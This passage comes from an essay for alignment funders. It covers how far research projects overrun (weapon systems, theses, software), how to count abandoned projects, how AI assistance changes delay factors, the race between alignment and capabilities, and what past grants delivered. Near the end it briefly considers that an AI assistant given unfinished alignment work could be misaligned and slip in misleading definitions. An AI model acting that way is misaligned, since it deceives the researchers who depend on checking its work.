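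Theses and homework are short and mostly the work of one person. Developing a weapon system is closer to pursuing a research agenda. *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development* (Marshall and Meckling, 1962), a study from RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, compared the predicted and actual dates on which ten weapon systems came into service. The systems took 1.1 to 2.5 times as long as predicted, with a mean and a median of 1.5, and were two years late on average. These figures imply that the original plans were roughly two to six years long, about the length of an ambitious alignment agenda. None of the delays happened because the Air Force spent less than planned.

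*Overruns and Errors in Estimating Development Cost, Time, and Outcome* (Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues, 1971) summarises RAND's cost figures, in which harder projects overran their estimates by more. Equipment that needed only a small technical advance cost 1.3 times the early estimate on average, and equipment that needed a large one cost 4.2 times. These ratios are for production cost, and a project can go far over budget without being equally late. Marshall and Meckling say that predictions of time also got worse as projects became more ambitious, but they give no separate figures.

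The older evidence on industrial research also mostly concerns costs. *Some Evidence on the Accuracy of Forecasts for R&D Projects* (Thomas, 1971) called this evidence limited and said it suggested that cost estimates were extremely inaccurate. One of the better sources, *Characteristics and Implications of Forecasting Errors in the Selection of R&D Projects* (Meadows and Marquis, 1968), covers 144 projects from five commercial laboratories. In one chemical company's laboratory, 38% of projects stayed within their estimated cost, and a quarter cost more than 2.4 times the estimate. The laboratories' estimates explained at most 25% of the variation in total project costs.

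Routine software projects are far more predictable. *The Impact of IT Projects' Complexity on Cost Overruns and Schedule Delays* (Taghi Zadeh and Kashef, 2022) examined 50 finished projects at Changepoint, a software company. The average project ran about 7% late and the worst 16%, so no k was higher than 1.16. More complex projects ran later, but the paper measured lateness in days, and the company defined complexity partly by planned duration. A long project will usually be more days late than a short one even if k is the same for both.

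Large IT projects can go much more wrong. Germany's lorry toll was due in January 2003 and started in 2005. The Standish Group, which regularly surveys IT projects, reported for 2012 that 39% finished on time and on budget, 43% overran and 18% failed completely. Its figures may be too pessimistic, since *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* notes that the group once put the average cost overrun at 89% when other surveys found 30–40%. The 18% still matters, because a list of finished projects would leave those failures out.

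### Counting the projects that never finished

Most of these records leave out abandoned projects. All ten of RAND's weapon systems came into service. They came from a cost study of 22 systems, and the Air Force had cancelled some programmes before anyone could record a final cost. Changepoint's 50 projects had all finished as well.

In the thesis study, the average of 55.5 days excludes four of the 37 students, who had still not handed in their theses when the researchers stopped keeping records two semesters later. If two semesters is about 240 days and all four had finished right after that, the average would have been about 75 days. The ratio of actual to predicted time would then be roughly 2.2 instead of 1.6, assuming the four had made much the same predictions as everyone else. They probably took longer, if they finished at all.

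Adding three abandoned projects to the seven in the earlier example has a similar effect. They never delivered, so they rank last:

1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.7, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0, never, never, never

The median now lies halfway between the fifth and sixth values, 2.0 and 2.5, so it rises from 1.7 to 2.25. The share of projects that took three times as long as promised or never finished rises more sharply, from one in seven among the finished projects to four in ten in the full list. The mean is now undefined because the abandoned projects have no completion time.

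Ranking abandoned projects last can look unfair to a team like OpenAI's Superalignment group, which the company dissolved long before its work was due. A more lenient method is to count each project as running until it stopped and ignore it after that, as medical statisticians do with patients who drop out of a study.

Suppose the three abandoned projects stopped at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.2 times their promised length. Nine projects were still running just before 1.0. One finished at each of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, leaving 6/9, or 67%, unfinished. One of the abandoned projects stopped at 1.5, which left five running. One of those finished at 1.7, cutting the unfinished share to 67% × 4/5, or 53%. Another finished at 2.0, cutting it to 53% × 3/4, or 40%. The share first falls below one half at 2.0, so the median is 2.0 instead of 2.25.

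The figure of 2.0 estimates how long projects would take if nobody ever stopped one, assuming the stopped projects were otherwise typical. Stopped projects are often atypical. Meadows and Marquis found that unsuccessful projects went further over budget than successful ones in all three laboratories where they could compare the two. A more practical question for a funder is when a result will arrive. A cancelled project never delivers its result, whatever the reason, so ranking it last is the better default. The exception is a project cancelled for a reason that cannot affect the new one. For example, a company's decision to reassign its own staff has little bearing on an independent team with its own grant.

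A funder who counts abandonment in this way should not also lower the payoff fraction f for it.

The best way to get a complete class is to select projects by when they started. DiMasi et al. did this to estimate the cost of new drugs. They took a random sample of compounds that companies first tested in people between 1970 and 1982, tracked the spending until 1987, and added the cost of the failures to the cost of the approved drugs. Companies abandon several compounds for each one that succeeds, and a sample of approved drugs would have left out all the abandoned ones. An alignment funder could similarly track every grant it made in 2022, including the forgotten ones.

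### A single factor or a distribution

Marshall and Meckling warned that multiplying every promised duration by a single average delay factor removes the bias but leaves a large error. The ten weapon systems they studied took 1.5 times as long as promised on average, so a three-year promise becomes a forecast of four and a half years. With the ratios they recorded, the actual time could have been anything from 3.3 to 7.5 years.

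For work with a deadline, the average alone can give absurd answers. Here is what the list of ten projects implies for a three-year plan:

| Years since the start | Chance that the result has arrived |
|---|---|
| 3 | 10% |
| 4.5 | 30% |
| 6 | 50% |
| 7.5 | 60% |
| 9 | 70% |
| Any later date | 70% |

Multiplying three years by the median factor of 2.25 gives 6.75 years. From that figure alone, we would expect the work to miss a six-year deadline, and therefore be worthless, but to meet a seven-year one. Yet the chance of having the result is 50% at both deadlines, because none of the ten ratios lies between 2.0 and 2.5.

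A single factor is still fine for a first sort of many small grants, or for telling a colleague roughly what to expect. For a large grant with a deadline, the funder should keep the whole list. With only ten cases, each one shifts the chance by ten percentage points, so the table is much less precise than it looks.

### Placing a project within its class

A new project may be faster or slower than the median of its class. In *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies*, Merrow, Chapel and Worthing (1979) identified the main sources of estimation error common to all the kinds of system they examined: how well planners had defined the system when they made the estimate, how much its scope changed later, and how much new technology it contained. A vague agenda that depends on an unproven idea therefore belongs in the slower half of its class.

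Who proposed the project also matters. In the chemical laboratory with the 38% success rate on cost, projects suggested by customers cost about 1.3 times the estimate, while those the laboratory proposed itself cost 2.2 times. Meadows and Marquis think this is because customers mostly wanted changes to existing products, while researchers preferred harder problems. Alignment researchers usually propose their own projects and also like hard problems.

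The funder should decide where a project falls among past projects, since people tend to rank themselves too high. Flyvbjerg (2012), in *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management*, describes new college students who expected, on average, to do better than 84% of their peers. His procedure for checking a forecast includes reviewing the forecaster's record on similar projects.

A simple way to use such a record is to add the team's past projects to the class. If the team in the example has run three similar projects, with ratios of 1.1, 1.3 and 1.4, the class grows to thirteen entries and its median falls from 2.25 to 1.7. That is a generous adjustment for three projects, and it is justified only if the team has listed everything it started. The new factor is still well above the team's own average of 1.3, which is reasonable because three good results could be partly luck.

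Better management is weaker evidence for a smaller delay factor. Meadows and Marquis cite a study of 37 government-funded development projects, some of which used PERT, a method for charting the steps of a project and how they depend on each other. Overruns occurred at 40% of the laboratories that used PERT and 71% of those that did not. But the laboratories that adopted PERT may have been better run to begin with, so a carefully charted project plan justifies at most a small adjustment to the delay factor.

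A team's explanation of why it was late last time deserves less weight than the delay itself. When Buehler and colleagues asked students why they had finished late or on time, those who had finished late rated the causes they gave as more temporary and more specific to the task than those who had finished on time did. A key researcher may really have fallen ill during the last project. That illness won't happen again, but over three years something else will probably delay the work.

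Marshall and Meckling found that estimates improve as development goes on, but they can still be too low. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report on 44 chemical plants built around new processes, where managers underestimated the cost of completion at every stage. So a funder can use a smaller delay factor for the remaining work on a half-finished project, but it should probably still be above 1.

### No class fits alignment research well

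| Class | Actual compared with promised | Main problem as a guide to alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Honours theses (Buehler and colleagues) | 1.6 times the time | Short and nearly finished when the students made their forecasts |
| Weapon systems (Marshall and Meckling) | 1.1 to 2.5 times the time | Only finished systems, based on tested ideas |
| One chemical laboratory (Meadows and Marquis) | A quarter of projects above 2.4 times the cost | Costs instead of time |
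| Software at one company (Taghi Zadeh and Kashef) | At most 1.16 times the time | Only finished projects, mostly routine |
| School curricula (Kahneman's team) | About 4 times the time; 40% of earlier teams never finished | One team, and one expert's memory of the others |

The weapon systems seem closest to alignment research. They took years, they needed technology that did not yet exist, and the contractors had good reasons to promise too much. They could also become useless while engineers were still working on them. For instance, the United States was intent on building air-breathing intercontinental missiles when rapid progress on ballistic missiles and nuclear warheads made the air-breathing ones less useful.

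But RAND studied the later part of development, when engineers turn experimentally tested ideas into working equipment. Marshall and Meckling left out basic research, and said this was not because it is less uncertain. Much of alignment research is still a search for ideas that work. A k of 1.5 is therefore more likely to be too low than too high for an agenda like MIRI's, and more reasonable for a team turning a published method into a tool.

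Military contractors also worked to fixed requirements. If the electronics didn't work, the date slipped or the cost went up, and the Air Force seldom accepted much lower performance. An alignment team whose work isn't succeeding can change its goal, as several have done, and then the records never show the delay. A project that changed its goal therefore belongs with the unfinished ones in a reference class.

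Researchers may object that nobody should hold them to the original date because the original plan was for a different project. Cost estimators told Marshall and Meckling much the same thing about weapons whose design had changed. Marshall and Meckling replied that the Air Force had used the estimate to decide what to build and wanted to know how wrong such estimates turn out to be. Funders likewise rely on a promised date when they decide what to fund.

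Some agendas, such as understanding neural networks, have no end point, so the funder can apply k only to the dated claims inside them. Different claims may need different classes. Building a software tool for other researchers might belong with software, and showing that a new training method works on large models might belong with ambitious engineering. There may be no useful class for the final breakthrough, if the agenda needs one.

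Researchers often say that their project is unique, and alignment researchers have a better case than most. *Planning Fallacy* still advises people to ignore whatever is special about their own project, ask how long similar projects took, and accept the answer, however unwelcome.

Predictions based on past finishing times can be less accurate than people's own estimates. In the experiment with the computer assignment, students said that they typically finished schoolwork 1.3 days before the deadline. Applying that record directly would have given an average prediction of about 9.2 days, but the students took about 6.7. That prediction would have been 2.5 days too pessimistic, while students' unaided predictions were only 1.3 days too optimistic. The assignment, an hour-long tutorial, was perhaps easier than most schoolwork, which would make past schoolwork a poor reference class. Buehler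 and colleagues also asked other people to predict when these students would finish, and those people guessed too late as well.

So a project's special features can matter, if someone can show that such features made earlier projects faster. A team with a new idea for verifying AI systems, for example, can check how many earlier teams with new ideas finished on time. If nobody has tried anything comparable, that is normally a reason to expect a wider spread of outcomes, and it gives no reason to trust the team's own date.

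Uncertainty about the reference class also makes it easy to pick the one that gives the answer you wanted. The three-year plan would take about 3.2 years if the class is software, 4.5 if it is weapon systems, and 12 if it is Kahneman's curriculum team. An enthusiastic funder can defend choosing software, a sceptical one can defend choosing the curriculum team, and both will feel that they have taken the outside view. Britain and Denmark have made outside-view forecasts compulsory for some transport projects, but Flyvbjerg concedes that "any method can be gamed".

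A funder can guard against a biased choice of class by having someone with no stake in the grant write down the rules for the class before anyone collects the ratios. It also helps to repeat the calculation with two or three plausible classes. If the grant looks good with all of them, the choice of class doesn't matter. If it looks good only with software, the funder should be able to explain why this alignment research is like installing a business system.

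### Is three times as long typical?

Among projects that finish, taking three times as long as planned is a bad outcome. None of the ten weapon systems reached that ratio, and even some famous disasters were slightly below it. By Buehler and colleagues' dates, the Sydney Opera House took about 16 years instead of 6 (k of about 2.7), and Montreal's Olympic stadium got its retractable roof after 20 years instead of 7 (k of about 2.9).

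A threefold delay looks much less unusual when unfinished projects are included. If three projects in ten never deliver, more than 30% will fail or take at least three times as long as planned, even if almost every finished project does reasonably well. Three in ten is a guess, but it lies between the 18% of IT projects that failed in the Standish figures and the 40% of curriculum teams that never finished.

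For alignment work with a clear product and a method that already works on a small scale, a median k of about 2 seems reasonable, with 3 as a cautious figure. For an agenda that still needs its central idea, the median may be close to 3, and a funder should take seriously the possibility that the result never comes. The evidence for this higher median is thin, resting mostly on the RAND cost ratios, the curriculum teams, and the fact that the most ambitious alignment agendas have so far tended to end or change direction before anyone could say how late they were.

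## Whether AI assistance shortens the delay

Almost all the projects behind these delay factors ran without AI, which many researchers now use every day. Even if AI speeds up the work, k may not fall, because k is the actual time divided by the promised time, and a team that expects help from AI will promise an earlier date.

Suppose that without AI, a team would promise a result in three years and take six. If AI doubles the speed of all its work and the team plans for that, it will promise the result in a year and a half and take three years, so k, the actual time divided by the promised time, is still 2. AI lowers k only if it speeds up the work more than the team planned for, and raises k if it speeds it up less. Funders should ask applicants how much AI help they assumed when setting their dates.

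### What AI agents do in research

The most detailed public account from inside a company is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). By its own measurements, OpenAI had built an "automated research intern" by the target date it had announced the previous autumn. This is a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

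OpenAI's researchers do much of this work through agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth of users more than $7,000. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, whereas before June they had worked less than the humans. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI also had much more computing power than before. One team stopped holding office hours for colleagues with broken experiments.

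Most of these figures measure activity, and OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than the figures do. It also measured success, and found that agents got better at tasks of several lengths between January and July. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. People set the priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

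Results were more uneven in a November follow-up. Agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running finished models. The "intern" therefore still needs supervision on many tasks that take a few hours, even though it can do some that take days.

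METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the figure doubles about every 3.6 months. The rate of growth is more certain than the task lengths themselves. When ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but plausible errors in the human times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 either way.

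Everyday research is also messier than a test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google measured in their own work, at an 80% success rate. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's, so a funder should not use a benchmark figure in a research schedule without adjusting it.

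METR's November tests also included tasks that depend on judgment, and the models did much worse on these. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are similar to the daily work of many alignment researchers.

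Mathematics is at the other extreme. Newsroom America attributes gains in mathematics and coding to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success and is easiest to apply where a computer can check the answers. A computer can check several of this year's AI-written proofs line by line.

A delay factor estimated from projects that predate AI assistance is probably far too high for an alignment agenda whose remaining steps are precisely stated theorems. Few agendas have reached that point, because much of the work in a new theory goes into finding definitions worth proving things about. Suppose a theory needs six years of unaided work, four on definitions and two on proofs. If AI does the proofs in a week, the theory still takes about four years, a speedup of only 1.5 times. The speedup could be larger, since a researcher who can learn within days what follows from a definition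 will also discard bad definitions sooner.

### Bottlenecks

The same arithmetic applies to any project in which AI speeds up only some stages. If half the work in a six-year project becomes ten times as fast, the project takes 3.3 years, and if that half becomes instant, the project still takes three years.

Savings that feel large can also change a schedule less than expected. Suppose AI saves a scientist seven hours in a 40-hour week. If all of that time goes back into equally useful research, the scientist would work about 1.2 times as fast, and a six-year project would take about five years. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects those tasks to become the important bottlenecks.

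Checking takes time even when AI does the task. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, and more often on those that needed more expertise.

AI research itself has sped up despite bottlenecks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and staff interviews. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main estimate is that the capabilities of Anthropic's models have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the change. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.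 Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Even so, doubling the pace apparently took far more than twice the research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate. Capabilities depend on both better algorithms and more computing power for training, so if only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.

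Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that the rate of discovery grows with the square root of each:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power)

A company needs four times the labour to double its rate of progress with the same computing power, and nine times to triple it. Cotra then allows for good ideas getting harder to find and estimates that doubling the rate takes the equivalent of roughly ten times the researchers' time, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain.

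### Perceived and measured speed

Cotra notes that a tenfold gain is close to the gain of about twelvefold that Anthropic's staff report informally. Such self-reports are weak evidence. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) gave little weight to a staff survey, partly because METR's own past research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

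*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker et al., 2025) reports an early 2025 METR trial in which 16 developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

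A schedule built on that forecast would have run late even if the developers had estimated their unaided time perfectly. They would have promised the work in 0.76 times the unaided time and taken 1.19 times as long as unaided work, which gives a k of 1.19/0.76, or about 1.6.

The slowdown has not lasted. In a second experiment with newer tools, which METR reported in February 2026, returning developers took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less. Neither result clearly differed from zero, but the true gain was probably larger, because many developers avoided the experiment or withheld some tasks rather than work without AI. The tools have improved a great deal since then.

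The gap between perceived and measured speed is still a reason for caution, because people may keep misjudging their gains in either direction. Mowshowitz points out that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's estimate for Anthropic was well above that. A funder should ask a team for any timings it has of similar tasks done with and without AI. If there are none, it seems best to keep the historical k for plans that already assume AI help, and to widen its range on both sides.

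### The ratio argument

AI also speeds up development of the systems that alignment research is meant to make safe. If it speeds up both equally, the research finishes sooner but the deadline comes sooner too. One commenter on Vladimir Nesov's *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) wrote that finishing alignment work faster does not matter "if catastrophic ai is finished quickest".

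Suppose an agenda needs W years of unaided work, with the delay factor already included, and the deadline would be D years away without AI assistance. If AI makes the agenda a times as fast and brings the deadline c times as fast, the work takes W/a years and the deadline arrives after D/c. The work is on time only if

a/c > W/D

With six years of work and a deadline five years away, a/c has to be more than 1.2.

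| Speed-up of the agenda (a) | Speed-up of dangerous AI (c) | Work finished after | Deadline after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 years | 5 years | 1 year late |
| 2 | 2 | 3 years | 2.5 years | 6 months late |
| 10 | 10 | 0.6 years | 0.5 years | 5 weeks late |
| 3 | 2 | 2 years | 2.5 years | 6 months early |
| 1.2 | 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 2.5 years late |

With an equal speed-up, the agenda is less late in calendar time but still misses the deadline. The last row combines the modest gain of the scientist who saves seven hours a week with METR's estimate for Anthropic, and the result is much worse than with no AI.

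The formula treats everything as research that AI can accelerate, but some steps, such as an outside review or a new law, take a fixed time. Suppose an agenda needs five and a half years of research and then a six-month review, with a deadline seven years away. Without AI, it finishes a year early. If AI makes both the research and the approach of the deadline ten times as fast, the agenda takes 0.55 + 0.5 = 1.05 years, but the deadline arrives after 0.7 years. Fixed delays can also help if they hold up the dangerous system. For instance, its developer may have to wait for a new data centre while researchers work at AI speed.

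A funder also has to avoid counting c twice. Many recent forecasts of powerful AI already assume that AI will speed up its own development. If the funder's deadline comes from one of these forecasts, the funder only needs to apply the agenda's own speed-up.

No one seems to have measured a for alignment research in a way that can be compared with METR's estimate of c at Anthropic. It could be high because theoretical work needs few experiments, so extra labour should speed it up by more than the square root. Another commenter on Nesov's essay doubted that computing power would hold back alignment research at all. But the research group Epoch AI found that AI progress has accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, which makes training easier. Capabilities work has plenty of scores that can be checked this way, while much alignment work depends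 on the kind of judgment at which METR's models did badly. I think a is probably above c for precisely stated theorems and some engineering, and below it for work where researchers are still looking for the right question.

Companies and governments can also change the ratio. In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, which would lower c. Restricting a single model may not be enough. In August, OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model, and the computing power used by Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. If companies gave that computing power to alignment research instead, a would rise while c fell.

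### Handing unfinished work to AI

Nesov thinks research that would take people decades can be worth doing even if powerful AI is close, although the ratio argument counts against it. Future AIs could take up whatever research agendas exist when they arrive. People will be better able to direct that work if they already understand it, so even a "hopelessly incomplete" agenda gives the AIs a goal. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AIs' judgment of what to study. Nesov applies this mainly to theory, such as the study of how ideal agents make decisions, because interpretability is more likely to be useful soon anyway.

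In reply, Charbel-Raphaël accepted that a half-finished paper is probably better than nothing, but guessed that short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful. It also takes time away from work on the systems people are building now. The theory may be misguided and entrench bad ideas in the AI that inherits it. Theorists also have an obvious motive to believe an argument that lets them continue their current work.

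The size of the discount depends on what the unfinished work adds. Suppose a finished theory would be worth 100 units, and there is a 40% chance that AI able to finish it arrives in time. If that AI would succeed 30% of the time starting from nothing and 40% of the time starting from the human work, the human work is worth 0.4 × 0.1 × 100, or 4 units. If the human work instead raised the chance of success to 60%, it would be worth 12. Charbel-Raphaël's factor of ten lies between these cases. A human head start adds less as AI gets better at choosing its own research directions.

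The argument works only if there is a period before the deadline when AI can do the research. That period has already begun for theorems, but for open-ended research it may be short or never come. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and the same system would also speed up work on capabilities.

Someone also has to direct the AI to work on the agenda and pay for it. Commenters disagreed about who that would be. One argued that companies' agents will only pursue research that the companies' leaders respect, so theorists should work on their credibility. Another replied that models nearly as good as the best are sold publicly, and outsiders can run them on whatever they like. A third expected companies to keep most of their computing power for themselves once AI could automate research. Outsiders can still buy a lot of help if they have the budget. Over a year of 250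 working days, matching the AI use of OpenAI's median researcher would cost about $150,000 per person, and matching that of its heaviest users would cost at least $1.75 million. A grant that pays only for salaries may leave a team unable to delegate any work to AI.

The work also has to be clear enough for an AI to continue. A successor can use a written problem, definitions, and a record of which approaches failed and why. MIRI kept most of its 2017 research private, so its failed directions give outside AI researchers little to build on, while anyone can give a model the published papers on infra-Bayesianism. A funder can already test whether a team's notes help by giving them to one current model and giving another only a one-page statement of the problem. If an expert who isn't told which model had the notes cannot tell the results apart, the notes are probably adding little. The funder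 would have to repeat the test as models improve.

Finally, people have to be able to check what the AI produces. Another commenter objected to Nesov that the assistant would itself be misaligned and could not be trusted. This objection is weaker where a proof checker can verify every step, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. But a proof checker cannot verify that the theorem's assumptions describe a real AI system, and a misleading definition could go unnoticed. People can check empirical work by rerunning the experiments, but there is no such test for philosophical arguments, and METR found that models are still worse than people at judging them. Researchers who intend to hand over an agenda should therefore spend part of their effort deciding what would count as a correct answer, because AI can currently help least with that part and everyone who takes up the work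 will need it.

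## Estimating how much of a promised result will arrive

A team that finishes on time, with or without AI, can still deliver much less than it promised. The payoff fraction f, the share of the promised value that arrives, has to account for three ways this can happen. The team may get no usable result, a weaker result than it promised, or a good result that AI developers never use, perhaps because it makes their models slower or more expensive to run.

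### Multiplying the losses

The three losses combine by multiplication:

f = chance of a usable result × its strength compared with the promise × the share of developers who use it

Suppose a team promises a tool for auditing AI models. A funder gives the team a 70% chance of producing a tool that works at all. If the tool works, the funder expects it to deliver 60% of the promised benefit and expects 80% of the developers who matter to use it. Then f is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about a third, although none of the three guesses is very pessimistic.

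Strength here means how much a result improves on what people could do without it, which can differ a lot from its raw performance. Suppose auditors working without a tool find 50% of the problems planted in a model, the tool's developers promise to raise that to 90%, and the finished tool raises it to 60%. The tool reaches two-thirds of the promised score but delivers only a quarter of the promised improvement, 10 percentage points instead of 40.

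Outside researchers have little control over whether developers use their work. Anthropic's interpretability researchers could try their method on Claude Opus 4.6 because their company was releasing it. An outside team has to persuade a developer to try its method, so the funder should ask a few developers in advance whether they would run it and how much extra cost they would accept.

If the funder's list of delay factors already includes abandoned projects, the estimated chance of a usable result should account only for the risk that a team finishes the work and finds that it fails.

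The factors also depend on each other, since developers are more likely to use a strong result than a weak one. Suppose a usable tool is equally likely to be excellent or poor. An excellent tool gives the full benefit and every developer uses it, while a poor one gives a fifth of the benefit and a fifth of developers use it. Benefit and use both average 60%, and multiplying the averages gives 36%. But the true average is (1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2)/2, or 52%. When the cases differ this much, working out each one separately and then taking the average is better.

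A sceptic can make almost any agenda look hopeless by splitting the work further, into steps such as hiring, collecting data, getting a first result and repeating it on a larger model. Ten steps with an 80% chance each leave only an 11% chance of success.

Multiplying the chances of each step tends to give too low an estimate, because success at one step is usually evidence that the next will succeed too. Suppose half of all teams are strong and have a 90% chance at each step, while the other half have a 30% chance. A funder who can't tell them apart would give each step a 60% chance, and multiplying would give 22% for three steps and 5% for six. The true figures are 38% and 27%, because a team that has passed the first few steps is probably a strong one. Teams also find ways around a failed step, and a list of requirements usually leaves those out.

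Three factors are enough for most grants. The funder should multiply them and compare the result with how similar grants turned out. If about half of those grants did what their funder hoped, an estimate of 5% needs a good explanation.

### What past grants delivered

Few funders have published a systematic check of what their grants achieved. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants, many of them small and speculative, to reduce risks of global catastrophe, including from AI. Nuño Sempere looked into 23 grants it made in November 2018 and April 2019, and published the totals in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021). The grantees had at least two years to produce something by then.

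| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, met or beat expectations. Six others had very little information, so the true rate is between 48% and 74%, depending on how many of those six succeeded. As a share of the money granted, it is between 41% and 76%.

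Sempere writes of "a 30 to 40% success rate" without explaining the figure. Perhaps he was counting all 28 grants from the two rounds, including five he left unscored because of possible conflicts of interest. Eleven successes would be 39% of those grants by number and 33% by money. But this treats every unscored grant as a failure, which is too harsh. When Sempere followed up on some of the grantees with no visible output, he found some had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

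These rates measure the share of successes rather than the total value delivered, so none of them is a payoff fraction. Suppose a grant that beat expectations delivered 1.5 times the expected value, one that met them delivered all of it, one that fell short delivered half, and one that failed delivered nothing. The 17 grants with known outcomes would then have delivered 91% of what the fund expected, even though six of them fell short or failed. The fund may also have expected less than the applicants promised. If it expected only half of what each applicant promised, f would be about 46%.

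The chance of getting nothing is easier to estimate from the table. Three of the 23 grants were unsuccessful, or nine if all the unclear ones failed, which gives a range of 13% to 39%.

Sempere could rarely tell whether anyone used the results. One of the two evaluations he published in detail covers a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles to make videos about AI alignment. Miles's nine videos over the next two years averaged 107,000 views, up from about 20,000, and Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. But he said its value probably depends on whether the videos lead people to become researchers or donors, which is hard to measure.

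The other detailed evaluation concerns a community hub in Moscow. Neither grant paid for alignment research, and Sempere kept the remaining evaluations private, so outsiders can't calculate a rate for alignment research alone. He also worked quickly, mostly from online searches. He observed that grantees who had already done similar work did significantly better than the rest, which may be his most useful observation for a funder.

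The accuracy of funders' predictions about their own grants is another source of evidence. Staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) could attach predictions to a grant proposal, such as a 70% chance that the grantee would reach a milestone within a year. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analysed the results. Of 2,850 predictions, 1,345 had come due, and staff had scored 743 of those as true or false.

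| Stated chance | Predictions scored | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 63% |

The staff were mostly well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as they had predicted. The clear exception is the last row, where only five of eight near-certain predictions came true. Eight is a small sample, but if each prediction had a 90% chance of coming true, three or more would fail only about 4% of the time.

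Good calibration alone doesn't help a funder choose between grants. Since 51% of the predictions came true, someone who answered 51% every time would have been perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about any grant. The ability to tell likely successes from likely failures is called resolution. Prieto calculated it by averaging, over all the predictions, the squared difference between the success rate in each prediction's band and the overall rate. The result was 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 0.25, so the forecasts explained only about 15% of the variation in outcomes.

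One likely reason is that staff made most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes. They also usually chose what to predict and scored their own predictions, so even the modest resolution may be overstated.

The predictions covered all of Open Philanthropy's work, and Prieto gives no separate figures for AI. The examples include a COVID-19 vaccine trial and commitments to stop keeping hens in cages. Some predictions were about whether a grantee would hire staff or whether Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant, neither of which reveals much about the value of the research.

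No funder seems to have published a similar scorecard for alignment grants since then. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues list 327 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund paid between January 2022 and April 2023, fourteen times as many as Sempere reviewed, but their report covers only where the money went. Coefficient Giving still uses forecasts internally but does not seem to have released newer accuracy figures.

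Townsend (2023) wrote *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* for Giving What We Can, which advises donors. He relied heavily on how Longview Philanthropy selects its grants, because the fund was new and direct evidence about results is scarce in this field. Experts often disagree even on whether a particular grant did good or harm. Still, one person could do a rough check by repeating Sempere's online search for all 327 grants, which would take about eight weeks at an hour per grant.

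### Why the best-looking proposal disappoints

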